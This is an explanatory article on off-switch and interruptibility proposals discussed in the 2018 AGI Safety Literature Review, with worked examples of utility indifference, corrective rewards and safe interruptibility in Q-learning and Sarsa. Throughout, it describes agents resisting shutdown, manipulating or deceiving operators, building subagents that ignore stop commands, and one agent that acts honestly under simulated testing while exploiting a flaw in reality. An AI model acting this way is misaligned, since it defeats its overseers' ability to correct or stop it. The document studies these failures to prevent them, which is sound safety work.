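# Off-switch and interruptibility proposals in the 2018 AGI Safety Literature Review

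## What the 2018 review says about agents that resist shutdown

In AI safety research, corrigibility is an agent's disposition to cooperate with, or at least not resist, people who try to correct it or shut it down. Researchers study it because a machine that can plan towards a goal may also be able to plan around its own off switch. By 2018 they had published several designs meant to prevent this, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) sorted under three headings: indifference, ignorance and uncertainty.

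All three authors worked at the Australian National University. They wanted to give people entering the field an accessible, up-to-date collection of references on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The review briefly covers topics ranging from definitions of intelligence to public policy. It appeared as a nine-page paper in the survey track of IJCAI, a large AI conference, and Everitt and colleagues refer readers of that version to an extended one for the full bibliography. Section 5.3, on corrigibility, is about 350 words long and lists proposals more than it assesses them, so the absence of an objection there does not mean that nobody had raised one.

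### Why a machine would resist its off switch

In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose them, given what it has observed. The goal is expressed numerically, either by a utility function, which scores every possible outcome, or by a reward function, which usually gives the score in parts over time. Reward functions are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total score, which is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

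The standard example of resistance is a robot built only to play chess, which comes from Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it ranks any action that lets this happen very low and will act to prevent it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that a nine-year-old nephew could follow this argument and explain it to friends, while members of lecture audiences had stood up red in the face to dispute it.

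Suppose, for illustration, that a chess-playing robot scores one point per win and expects 100 more wins. There is a 10 percent chance that its operator will switch it off before the next game, and jamming the switch would take long enough to make it miss one win. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 points, and jamming it is worth 100 − 1 = 99. More generally, let *p* be the chance that someone presses the switch, *V* the value the agent expects from carrying on in the cases where someone would have pressed it, and *c* the value it gives up to prevent the press. If shutdown itself scores zero, the agent does better by resisting whenever *pV* > *c*, even if its goal has nothing to do with chess and it has no fear of death.

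Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its general form, the instrumental convergence thesis: some intermediate goals help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Staying in operation is one of these goals. Bostrom qualifies the claim more than people who repeat it tend to. The final goal must extend some way into the future, and the agent will care about its survival "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions but not all. Bostrom also dislikes Omohundro's word "drives", because it suggests an urge that willpower might overcome. Filing a tax return, for example, is a common instrumental goal, but people don't have a drive to do it. Everitt and colleagues still use the word, in the phrase "self-preservation drives". The tax return comparison fits what follows better, because if resistance to shutdown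 results from a calculation, a designer can remove it by changing a term in that calculation.

An agent also has a reason to resist changes to its goals. If it maximises a utility function U, it will do worse by U once somebody replaces U with another function, so it has a reason to stop the replacement. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) add in *Corrigibility* that telling the agent its programmers meant to give it a different goal does not help. The agent still rates the switch by U, and rates it poorly, so the information gives it a reason to deceive its programmers. Bostrom thinks preserving goals may matter even more than survival for software, since a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops.

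In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) considered objections from four directions, including moral realism and the messiness of human motives, and judged them far from conclusive. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested the framework's thesis with decision theory and found that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards preserving its desires, even when those desires are random. This is a weaker claim than that almost any agent will fight its operators, but it is enough to make the problem worth solving in advance.

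The argument also depends on how the agent works. In section 5.2, Everitt and colleagues summarise an earlier paper by Everitt, Daniel Filan and others (2016) that formalises the case for goal preservation. The case holds if the agent plans with a model of the world and judges future scenarios by its current utility function, if it can predict how a modification would change its later policy, and if the utility function does not itself favour the modification. Many agents fail one of these conditions. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, does not predict how a modification would change the agent's policy, and a reward function that the agent is still learning may well favour a change. Section 5.3 presents both kinds of agent as routes to corrigibility, though the review does not mention the connection.

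### What a corrigible agent would do

The review introduces corrigibility in its list of open problems, as a question: if the designers get something wrong, "will the agent cooperate in us trying to fix it?" The term comes from Soares and colleagues, whose definition asks for a good deal more than a machine that stops on command. A corrigible agent, on their account:

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
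- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

Formally, the agent's utility function must also give it no incentive to cause its own shutdown. An agent that gets too much utility from being shut down might do something harmful on purpose so that its programmers press the button.

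They also stress the difference between an agent that cannot resist shutdown and one that has no reason to. They consider penalties for deception or for blocking the button a poor fix, because the agent would still search for ways to mislead people that the penalties do not cover. They would prefer a system that never runs that search. Simple machines do not pose this problem, which starts when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code or talking its programmers out of pressing the button.

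Section 5.3 has a narrower aim than this definition. Everitt and colleagues present its approaches as ways to "counter the self-preservation drives", which concerns only the agent's reasons to resist shutdown. Removing those reasons does not give the agent a reason to repair a broken shutdown button. If the agent is indifferent to whether shutdown happens, it will not make even a small sacrifice to prevent shutdown or to keep it possible.

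### Three approaches and a fourth paragraph

The review announces "three rather different approaches", and the inequality *pV* > *c* is a handy way to see how they differ.

In the indifference approach, the designer adds a term to the reward function, or otherwise modifies it, so that the agent expects the same total reward whether or not a chosen event happens, such as shutdown or a software correction. Roughly, the change makes up for whatever the agent would lose by being shut down, so the loss *V* falls to zero and resistance is no longer worth any effort. Everitt and colleagues cite work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) as an application of this idea to safe interruptibility, the property that repeated interruptions do not teach a learning agent to avoid or seek them.

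For the idea of indifference, the review cites *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), which the extended version's bibliography credits to Armstrong alone. The idea dates back to at least 2010, when Armstrong's *Utility indifference* described a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI would only have to take control of the explosives or the person to escape this threat. The bibliography omits that report, so a newcomer who follows the review's references will find indifference presented as a family of methods for managing rewards and may miss the problem that prompted it.

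Ignorance changes the *p* that the agent acts on, so that it behaves as if shutdown or modification were certain not to happen and makes no effort to prevent it. The review's example is a Q-learning agent, which behaves as if it will always act optimally in future and so disregards the possibility that someone will change its software or policy. An agent can be ignorant in this sense without lacking information. Ignorance is closer to indifference than "rather different" implies. Everitt and colleagues note that the two are equivalent in a certain sense, and Armstrong and O'Rourke list "effective disbelief", acting as if an event would never happen, among the goals of indifference methods.

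Uncertainty about the reward function changes what the agent learns from a press of the switch, without changing the score or the probability. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the agent serves a human's reward function that it doesn't know and must learn about by interacting with the human. If the human reaches for the switch, the agent takes this as evidence that being off has a higher reward than staying on. So when someone would press the switch, *V* is probably negative, and resisting would be a mistake by the agent's own standards. The off-switch game, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), is a small model of a robot that chooses between acting, switching itself off and letting a human decide. The review cites it as support for the claim that CIRL agents can be "naturally corrigible".

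Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz (2018), in *The "big red button" is too late*, argue that detecting misbehaviour as early as possible is an essential part of corrigibility. If operators notice the trouble only after the harm, the agent's willingness to shut down does not prevent it. Arnold and Scheutz therefore propose a framework that continually puts the agent through simulated ethics tests and monitors its behaviour on them.

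Testing the agent in simulation leaves its incentives unchanged, which is presumably why the review does not count this proposal as a fourth approach to self-preservation. The tests are meant to give the person at the switch enough warning to press it in time, and designers could combine them with any of the other proposals. They are informative only to the extent that the agent behaves the same way inside the simulation as outside it. Everitt and colleagues report the proposal without comment.

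### The limits that the review states

Section 5.3 gives limits only for uncertainty, not for indifference or ignorance. Everitt and colleagues write that the uncertainty result depends on assumptions about the human's rationality and the agent's level of uncertainty, but they don't specify those assumptions. They add that the agent may ignore a shutdown command when the human is likely to choose badly. They note that Smitha Milli and colleagues consider this a feature, while Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers it a bug.

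The review's list of open problems includes subagents, which are helpers an AGI might create, such as copies of itself on other machines. Such helpers "may not get the message" when the original shuts down. This problem is directly relevant to any off switch, but section 5.3 does not refer back to it. The section on specifying values warns that because people do not always act rationally, a naive use of CIRL may lead the agent to infer the wrong reward function. It adds that without some assumption about the kind of irrationality, the agent can learn nothing about the reward function.

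Soares and colleagues, whom the review cites for the word corrigibility, had already criticized indifference in 2015. They showed that an agent built on their version of it would not make even a small sacrifice to ensure that the machines it builds obey shutdown commands. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt (the review's first author) wrote that utility indifference gives an agent no incentive to preserve shutdown equipment that it uses only during shutdown, or to make sure that it receives the correct instruction. They wrote that CIRL agents may ignore instructions if the human is less rational or if the agents start with inaccurate prior beliefs. They concluded that nobody had yet devised an algorithm that gives a system the incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples.

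These criticisms come down to three questions that one can put to each proposal.

An agent should neither prevent nor provoke the pressing of its off switch, including by influencing the person who would press it. Carey and Everitt point out a less obvious failure, in which the agent makes itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do harm, so a sensible overseer has no reason to request a shutdown.

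One question is whether the agent keeps the off switch working. A shutdown request has to shut down the agent and anything it has built, and someone or something has to maintain the equipment that carries out the request.

Off-switch proposals can also depend on assumptions about the human or the learning algorithm. One may need a person who asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, which Carey and Everitt call vigilance. Another may work only for agents that learn in a particular way.

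## Utility indifference, which compensates the agent for shutdown

One way to stop an agent from resisting its off switch is to compensate it for shutting down. Suppose an agent expects 10 points if it keeps running and 2 if it shuts down. There is an even chance that the operator will press the button, and the agent loses 1 point if it blocks the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 6 points on average, and blocking it is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent blocks it. Now add 8 points whenever the agent shuts down on command. Leaving the button alone is then worth 10 whether or not the operator presses it. Blocking is still worth 9, so the agent no longer has a reason to do it.

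The agent leaves the button alone only if the bonus is about the right size. Suppose it can prevent or guarantee a press, but loses *c* in utility by interfering. If the bonus is below 8 − 2*c*, the agent does best by blocking the button, and if the bonus is above 8 + 2*c*, it does best by getting someone to press it. When *c* is 1, any bonus between 6 and 10 works. A more capable agent would probably lose less by interfering, and as *c* shrinks, the range narrows toward exactly 8. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that the agent has an incentive to use manipulation to prevent the press if the bonus is too low and to cause it if the bonus is too high.

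Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent with the same problem. The agent runs a car factory. It earns 2 points for each petrol car built before people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 points for each one built after that. In each time step it can build ten petrol cars, or build nine and lobby for an earlier or later press. When each electric car built after the press earned 1.5 points, the agent lobbied for a later press. At 2 points it did not lobby, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

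Designers will rarely know the right bonus in advance, and it will change with the agent's prospects. If the first agent gets lucky and continuing to run becomes worth 30 points, the bonus must rise from 8 to 28. Designers therefore need a rule that updates the bonus.

### Armstrong's formula

Armstrong supplied such a rule in the 2010 report about the AI and the explosives. It starts from an event X with two possible outcomes, 1 and 0, where 1 sets off the explosives. Take all the possible worlds in which X takes place, and group together those that have the same history up to X. Within a group E, let E1 be the worlds where X comes out 1 and E0 the worlds where it comes out 0. U(E1) and U(E0) are the average utilities of the two sets, weighted by probability. The agent keeps its original utility *u* everywhere except in E1, where its utility becomes

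*v* = *u* − U(E1) + U(E0).

In the running example, this turns the value of shutdown into 2 − 2 + 10 = 10. The formula shifts the utility of every world in E1 by the same amount, so the agent can still prefer an orderly shutdown to a messy one. Its main attraction is that it works even if nobody understands what *u* rewards, since Armstrong had in mind utility functions too complicated for people to follow.

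Grouping by history matters because the agent may learn things before X. Armstrong gave an example in the comments on his blog post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*. An AI values survival at 2 points and destruction at 0, unless it has a backup, in which case destruction is also worth 2. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that it has a backup, destruction is worth 1 on average, so a designer who ignored history would add 1 point to every world where the explosives go off. If the AI then learns that it has no backup, destruction is worth 1 point to it and survival 2, so it has a reason to resist again. Nick Bostrom had pointed out this flaw in Armstrong's first version. Grouping by history gives the worlds without a backup their own correction of 2 points, so the AI remains indifferent after learning that it has no backup.

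Armstrong cautioned that X should be something like a quantum measurement, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment, with the explosives set to go off if it comes out 1, which it almost always will. He gave two reasons for choosing such an event. Its probability stays constant, and it leaves some worlds in which the explosives fail, which is necessary because U(E0) is an average over those worlds. If the agent worked out beforehand that X could not come out 0, the average would be zero divided by zero.

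Armstrong expected an indifferent agent that rewrites itself to replace its utility function only with another indifferent one, since it would normally gain nothing by dropping the correction. But he warned that this is "not automatically true". For example, the agent might raise the value of defecting in worlds where X never happens, which would leave the formula intact but defeat its purpose. An AI would also be much better than people at sorting possible worlds into groups, and Armstrong considered it potentially dangerous to let it do this.

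A commenter on the post raised a more practical problem. The corrected agent acts as if the explosives could not go off, but the person watching it may have other ways to stop it, such as calling someone at the power plant. The agent therefore still has a reason to seem cooperative until it is strong enough to survive all of them. Armstrong replied that the agent might at least neutralise the other countermeasures first, which would give people time. I think this is a modest defence and the commenter's objection is stronger, because the formula makes an agent indifferent to only one event, and people who want to stop an AI will also try other methods.

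### The lottery objection

Another commenter thought that indifference would make an agent behave absurdly. Suppose a lottery ticket has a 99 percent chance of losing 1 point and a 1 percent chance of winning 99 points, so it is worth nothing on average. The agent buys a ticket and commits to dying if it loses, so it survives only if it wins. If the agent values death as much as survival, the commenter argued, this plan is worth 99 points.

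This version fails when worlds are grouped by history. The draw happens before the agent dies, so worlds with a losing ticket form their own group. An agent that dies after losing gets the value of surviving after losing, which is −1, so it gains nothing from the commitment.

The blog post had grouped worlds by what the AI could observe before X, and the commenter then tried to get around this grouping. In the commenter's example, the agent builds a helper that plays the lottery at 11 pm and tries to kill the agent if the ticket loses. The agent shuts off its sensors until midnight, when it will learn whether anyone tried to kill it. Because it has observed nothing, all these worlds fall into one group, and the ticket won in most of those where nobody attacked the agent.

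Armstrong replied that the helper can't choose the outcome of X. It can only activate the detonator, and a quantum measurement then decides whether the explosives go off. The ticket has already lost by then, whatever the measurement's outcome, so the agent's compensation is still the value of surviving with a losing ticket. The commenter agreed and attributed part of the confusion to the definition in terms of observations. The objection therefore fails against the 2010 design, but the reply relies on the agent being unable to influence the probability of X, and an agent can influence a person's decision to press a button.

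### Corrective rewards

Armstrong and O'Rourke adapted the idea to agents that switch from one reward function, R, to another, R′. Just after the switch, the agent receives a single corrective reward:

C = V\*(R) − V(R′).

V\*(R) is the most the agent could have expected from then on under the old reward function, and V(R′) is what it expects under the new one. With the numbers above, C is 10 − 2 = 8. Adding V\*(R) compensates the agent for what it loses, so it has no reason to prevent the switch. Subtracting V(R′) takes away what it gains, so it has no reason to cause the switch or prepare for it at the expense of its current task.

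Armstrong and O'Rourke's example shows why the second term is needed. A robot at a concert gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later works at the bar, where it earns a reward for serving anyone with a wristband. It can expect about 0.50 points per customer if it does the first job properly and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it gives everyone a wristband. A corrective reward between the two jobs cancels the gain from the extra wristbands. The robot then gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and at the bar it still serves anyone who has one. Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that an agent with this corrective reward behaves optimally for R before the switch and for R′ after it.

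They acknowledge a weakness in the correction. Deleting C would not change the agent's expected reward, so the agent has no reason to keep it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than V(R′), which would give the agent a small incentive to keep C.

### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues tested indifference in a model with three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has a normal utility function for its task and a shutdown utility function that rewards shutting down. The designer has to combine the two into one function that meets five requirements. The table shows how Soares and colleagues judged indifference against these requirements.

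| Requirement | Does an indifferent agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| Shut down if someone presses the button | Yes |
| Have no incentive to prevent a press | Not always: it may prevent presses that would follow good news |
| Have no incentive to cause a press | Not always: it may arrange presses that would follow bad news |
| Build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands | No |
| Otherwise pursue the normal goal | Yes, but as if nobody would press the button |

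The correction depends on the agent's first action. For any first action, it makes the shutdown case worth as much, on average, as the case where nobody presses the button. The agent therefore ranks its first actions only by how well they serve its normal goal when the button isn't pressed. This explains why the agent won't sacrifice any of that goal to block the button, and it also explains the proposal's failures.

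Suppose the button in the running example has jammed, and repairing it would take 1 point off the agent's score. The agent gets 10 if it leaves the button jammed and 9 if it repairs it, whether or not the operator then uses it, so it leaves the button jammed. Without the bonus, a repair would have cut its expected score from 10 to 5, so indifference makes the loss much smaller, but the agent still gains nothing to offset it. The five requirements do not mention repairs, although the broader definition of corrigibility by Soares and colleagues does.

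The agent treats its subagents in the same way. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that including a stop function, which makes the machines obey the shutdown button, lowers the agent's utility by 1 point, and that the shutdown utility function gives −10 if the machines keep running after a press. Without the stop function, the correction rises to 20, so the shutdown case is worth 10, the same as the normal case. With the stop function, both cases are worth 9. The agent therefore leaves the function out, and would do so even if the penalty were 1,000, because the correction would cancel that too.

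Soares and colleagues trace this to a conflict between two of their requirements. An agent that pursues its normal goal exactly as if there were no button will never give up anything to keep the button effective. Telling it to put preserving shutdown above everything else would not help either, since it might then use huge resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. *Corrigibility thoughts I*, a later blog post, likewise notes that indifferent agents do not create corrigible subagents and, before a change of goal, do not care about the goals they might receive.

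The failures over good and bad news raise the lottery objection again. An agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it can expect 5 points on average. It can also first build an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the no-press case is worth 10 points. The correction raises the shutdown case to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

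Grouping by history would help if the coin landed before the press, because the agent would then get only the value of continuing to run after tails. But if the arm never fails, the coin never lands tails with the button unpressed, so the formula divides zero by zero. Armstrong's quantum measurement avoids this problem, but an ordinary button doesn't. The arm itself is harmless, but an agent that can't reach its button might commit to doing damage whenever things go badly, to get its programmers to press the button.

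### Causal indifference

Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem. The agent would estimate what would happen if something outside its control set the button, rather than what is likely to be true in worlds where the button stays up. Jessica Taylor examined a design of this kind in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016).

The design uses a hidden three-sided die. Very rarely, the die lands on *a* and a mechanism holds the shutdown button up. Equally rarely, it lands on *b* and the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent's normal goal counts only after *a*, its shutdown goal counts only after *b*, and nothing counts otherwise. In the cases that count, the agent can't affect the button by force or persuasion, so it has no reason to try. It can see the button but not the die, so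 it pursues its normal goal while the button is up and shuts down when the button is pressed.

The agent gives weight to both cases, so it prepares for both. If it weights them equally, machinery without a stop function is worth 0, the average of 10 and −10. Machinery with a stop function is worth 5, the average of 9 and 1, so the agent now includes the stop function. The agent no longer gains from the arm that presses the button on tails, because the coin stays fair in the cases it plans for. It still leaves the jammed button jammed, because in those cases the mechanism sets the button, and the agent gains nothing by making it possible for a person to press it.

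Both of Taylor's problems arise because the agent ignores nearly everything that is likely to happen. It treats the position of the button as unrelated to what people want or do, so it will accept bets that make sense only on that assumption. It also plans for worlds where someone pushes the button and nothing happens. People in those worlds might turn to bombs, so the agent has a reason to stop them, for example by manipulating them psychologically. This problem is much like the call to the power plant.

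Carey and Everitt say that causal indifference gives agents a reason to follow shutdown instructions and to avoid building subagents that ignore them. They also construct a case in which both this design and ordinary utility indifference fail. A person wants the agent to shut down half the time, and asks for it at the right moments unless the agent manipulates them. Manipulation raises the agent's normal reward, so both kinds of agent manipulate the person and then obey whatever instruction they get. This leaves the person worse off on average than if the agent had simply shut down. Indifference removes the agent's incentive to change the instruction, but it doesn't protect the person from manipulation that increases the agent's reward in some other way.

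### Holtman's safety layer

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) adapted the 2010 idea to agents whose utility functions change. Soares and colleagues wrote that this version avoids the subagent failure but still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs, which leads them to take bad gambles. Holtman took from Armstrong's version the idea that the agent can calculate the balancing amount itself when someone presses the button. Designers then don't need to predict the amount, and nobody has to choose it at the time of the press, when the agent could lobby them.

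Holtman builds this into a safety layer that designers can add to any utility-maximising agent, and reports that the resulting agents meet all five requirements and a sixth. The proofs use a model in which agents can create subagents and people can change reward functions. In this model, the agents have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, an incentive the earlier designs lacked.

The proofs cover a large set of "non-hostile universes". In other universes, something may be strong enough to break the safety features. Holtman leaves open how to make an agent fail gracefully after a successful attack. Holtman also reports that a later paper found that an agent can meet all the requirements and still be less corrigible than people would like.

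Carey and Everitt list Holtman's work under utility indifference and do not exempt it from their negative assessment of existing algorithms. But they used the broader definition of corrigibility, while Holtman's proofs concern the formal requirements.

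## Safe interruptibility, in which the agent learns as if never interrupted

Utility indifference suits an agent that calculates in advance how much utility it would lose if someone pressed its off switch. An agent that learns by trial and error can end up avoiding its off switch without calculating this, because it receives less reward in the runs where someone stops it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proposed a way to prevent this.

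"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for the more important job of carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Trying to fetch a box is therefore worth only 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, and the operator has accidentally changed its job.

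Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training data would probably introduce its own bias. If operators mostly step in when a trip is going badly, for instance, the remaining trips will make a risky action look safer than it is. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the operator has given the robot the right reward function, so an interruption is not evidence that the goal is wrong.

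### Interruption as a change of policy

The first step in Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to model an interruption as a change to the agent's policy rather than its environment. When someone presses the button, an interruption policy, such as "stop moving", temporarily replaces the robot's own policy. The robot then takes actions it did not choose, but the environment responds to each action as it always did.

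The agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I and its own policy otherwise. I indicates whether to interrupt, based on what has happened so far. θ is the chance that the agent responds once someone has pressed the button, so at a θ of 0.9 it ignores one press in ten. This is by design, because an agent that people always stop at the same place may never learn what lies beyond it. θ then has to rise towards 1. One schedule that works for Q-learning is θ = 1 − 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the agent has visited its current state. The agent obeys 90 percent of presses after 100 visits and 99 percent after 10,000, so the button is least reliable early in training, when people are most likely to need it.

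Safe interruptibility is defined by a gap measured from each point in the agent's actual history, interruptions included. The gap is the difference between what the best possible policy would earn if nobody ever interrupted again and what the agent's policy would earn under the same condition. The agent's policy is safely interruptible if this gap shrinks to zero as learning continues, whatever the interruption policy and the rule for when to interrupt. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time shrinks to zero.

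Safe interruptibility rules out an agent that earns as much as it can given that people will interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with an example that has two states and a discount factor of 0.5, so a reward counts half as much for each step it is delayed. In the first state, action *a* earns 1 point and takes the agent to the second state, while action *b* earns 0.9 and leaves it where it is. In the second state, *a* again earns 1 point, but an interruption there forces the agent to take *b*, which earns nothing.

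Without interruptions, the agent does best by always choosing *a*, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Staying in the first state with *b* is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If interruptions occur at least half the time in the second state, an agent that keeps choosing *a* gets 1 point from the first step, at most 0.25 on average from the second and at most 0.5 from all later steps, for a total of at most 1.75. An agent that plans for interruptions therefore stays in the first state, where nobody can interrupt it. Its policy remains 0.2 points below the optimum of 2 however long it learns. To be safely interruptible, an agent has to keep entering the second state even though interruptions make its total lower than if it stayed in the first.

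### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether a learning agent ends up in the same place depends on a small detail of its algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, another standard algorithm, both keep a table of estimates. The entry Q(*s*, *a*) estimates what the agent will earn if it takes action *a* in state *s* and carries on from there. After each step the algorithm moves the entry part of the way towards a target, which combines the reward *r* that the agent has just received with the value of the next state, *s*′, discounted by γ:

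- Q-learning uses *r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′), where the maximum is the value of the best action in *s*′, whether or not the agent takes it.
- Sarsa uses *r* + γ Q(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action that the agent actually takes in *s*′.

Suppose both tables in the two-state example already hold the right values for a world without interruptions. In the second state, *a* is worth 2 and *b* is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The agent takes *a* in the first state, and then an interruption forces it to take *b* in the second. Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as without the interruption. Sarsa's is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If half the visits end in an interruption, Sarsa's targets average 1.75. In Sarsa's table, *b* in the first state is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the agent begins to prefer staying there.

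Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy the agent follows, interruptions included. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa is not. They make Sarsa safely interruptible by drawing the next action *a*′ from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption has made the agent do something else, and call this version Safe Sarsa.

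The proofs require a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A warehouse would violate this condition if the robot could fall down a lift shaft and never get out. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while otherwise settling on the actions with the highest estimates. The proofs cover only agents that store these estimates in tables, which large modern systems replace with neural networks.

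Orseau and Armstrong also adapt an idealised agent that no computer could run, to show that the idea extends beyond simple learners. This agent learns to act well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, and they prove that it meets the weaker version of the definition. This is their reply to the argument that a superintelligent agent would have to resist shutdown. But θ rises very slowly in this proof, as 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1) after *t* steps. With natural logarithms, the agent needs about 22,000 steps before it obeys 90 percent of presses, and more than 10⁴³ before it obeys 99 percent. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster. They also do not know whether every algorithm is easy to repair, and mention policy search, which adjusts the policy directly without a table of values.

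Safe interruptibility is harder when several agents learn side by side, because interrupting one changes what the others experience. The others can then learn the pattern of interruptions, even if each agent would ignore its own.

### The review's "ignorance"

Everitt and colleagues classify safe interruptibility under indifference, but they also use Q-learning as their example of ignorance. Ignorance describes Q-learning better, because its learning target leaves out interruptions rather than compensating the agent for them.

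For ignorance in general, the review cites a paper about agents that can rewrite themselves. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that gives the top score to everything. What it does next depends on how it evaluates the future:

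- A "hedonistic" agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then, so it makes the change.
- A "realistic" agent uses its current utility function and foresees that the change would make it play worse, so it refuses. For the same reason, it resists designers who want to correct a mistake in its goal.
- An "ignorant" agent also uses its current utility function but predicts the future as if its present policy would stay in place. Changing itself and leaving itself alone look equally good.

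The ignorant agent therefore has no reason to resist correction, but it may also damage itself by accident. In this framework, ordinary Q-learning does not count as modifying its own policy, so the claim that Q-learning disregards such changes comes from the review itself.

The review does not spell out the sense in which ignorance and indifference are equivalent, but Armstrong and O'Rourke do. Let Z be an event such as shutdown, and let P be its probability. An agent that is certain Z will not happen ranks its policies by E, the reward it expects if Z does not occur. Now take an agent with accurate beliefs, but give it a fixed reward *c* whenever Z occurs, whatever else it has done. It ranks its policies by

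P*c* + (1 − P)E.

If the agent cannot influence Z, then P is the same for every policy. The formula adds the same amount to every E and multiplies it by the same positive number, so both agents rank their policies in the same order.

If the agent can influence Z, the equivalence no longer holds. Suppose the agent earns 10 points if nobody shuts it down, there is an even chance of shutdown, and it can prevent shutdown by giving up 1 point. An agent that believes it won't be shut down compares 10 with 9 and leaves the switch alone. An agent that gets a fixed 4 points for shutdown compares 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 with 9, so it blocks the switch. The fixed reward would have to be close to 10 to prevent this, which would make it the carefully balanced bonus of utility indifference.

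Disbelief in shutdown also keeps an agent from preparing for it. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent that disbelieves in a coin landing heads will bet on tails at any odds. By the same logic, an agent that disbelieves in shutdown will not give up even a little reward to save its work or park out of the way first. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that people switch off at 2 am every night. It should finish or pause its tasks in time, and they think this may need a completely different solution.

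### Which algorithms ignore the switch

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests interruptibility in a small grid. The agent has to cross the grid to reach a goal, and one square on the way has a 50 percent chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends. The agent can take a longer route to step on a button that disables the interruption. The paper describes off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning as safely interruptible, provided that the interruption overrides the agent's action. It says that on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa are not safely interruptible, though a simple change can sometimes fix this.

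Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not determine whether it learns to disable interruption. They trained four algorithms on the off-switch grid. Q-learning did not press the button that disables the interruption, and neither did "Virtual Sarsa", which is on-policy and has the same update as Safe Sarsa. Ordinary Sarsa did press it, as did an evolution strategy, a method that tries variations of a policy and favours those that earn the most reward.

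According to Langlois and Everitt, whether an algorithm is safely interruptible depends on the quantity it optimises. An evolution strategy uses only the total reward, which interruptions reduce. They proved that any method that optimises total reward favours the policy that does best with the interruptions included. This partly answers Orseau and Armstrong's open question about policy search. Such methods are not safely interruptible as they stand, though someone may still find a fix.

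In another experiment by Langlois and Everitt, the agent can do a task in simulation or in reality. Doing the task honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function adds 1 point in either place. Before any real run, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real run and the agent receives −3 points. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw every time and kept getting caught. The evolution strategy found a policy that does the task honestly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that get caught are preferable despite their low scores, because they reveal the flaw to the supervisor.

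Ignoring interruptions has a downside, which appeared in tests on a grid that contains a bottle of whisky. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that disabled the switch avoided it. An algorithm that disregards changes to its actions cannot distinguish an operator's interruption from damage it does to itself.

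A designer can get both cases right by choosing which action the agent records. If the agent records the action it carried out, Q-learning ignores the interference. If it records the action it intended, the interference looks like part of the environment and the agent learns to avoid it. The 2016 guarantee for Q-learning therefore also depends on how engineers log interruptions.

### Agents with no preference for a longer run

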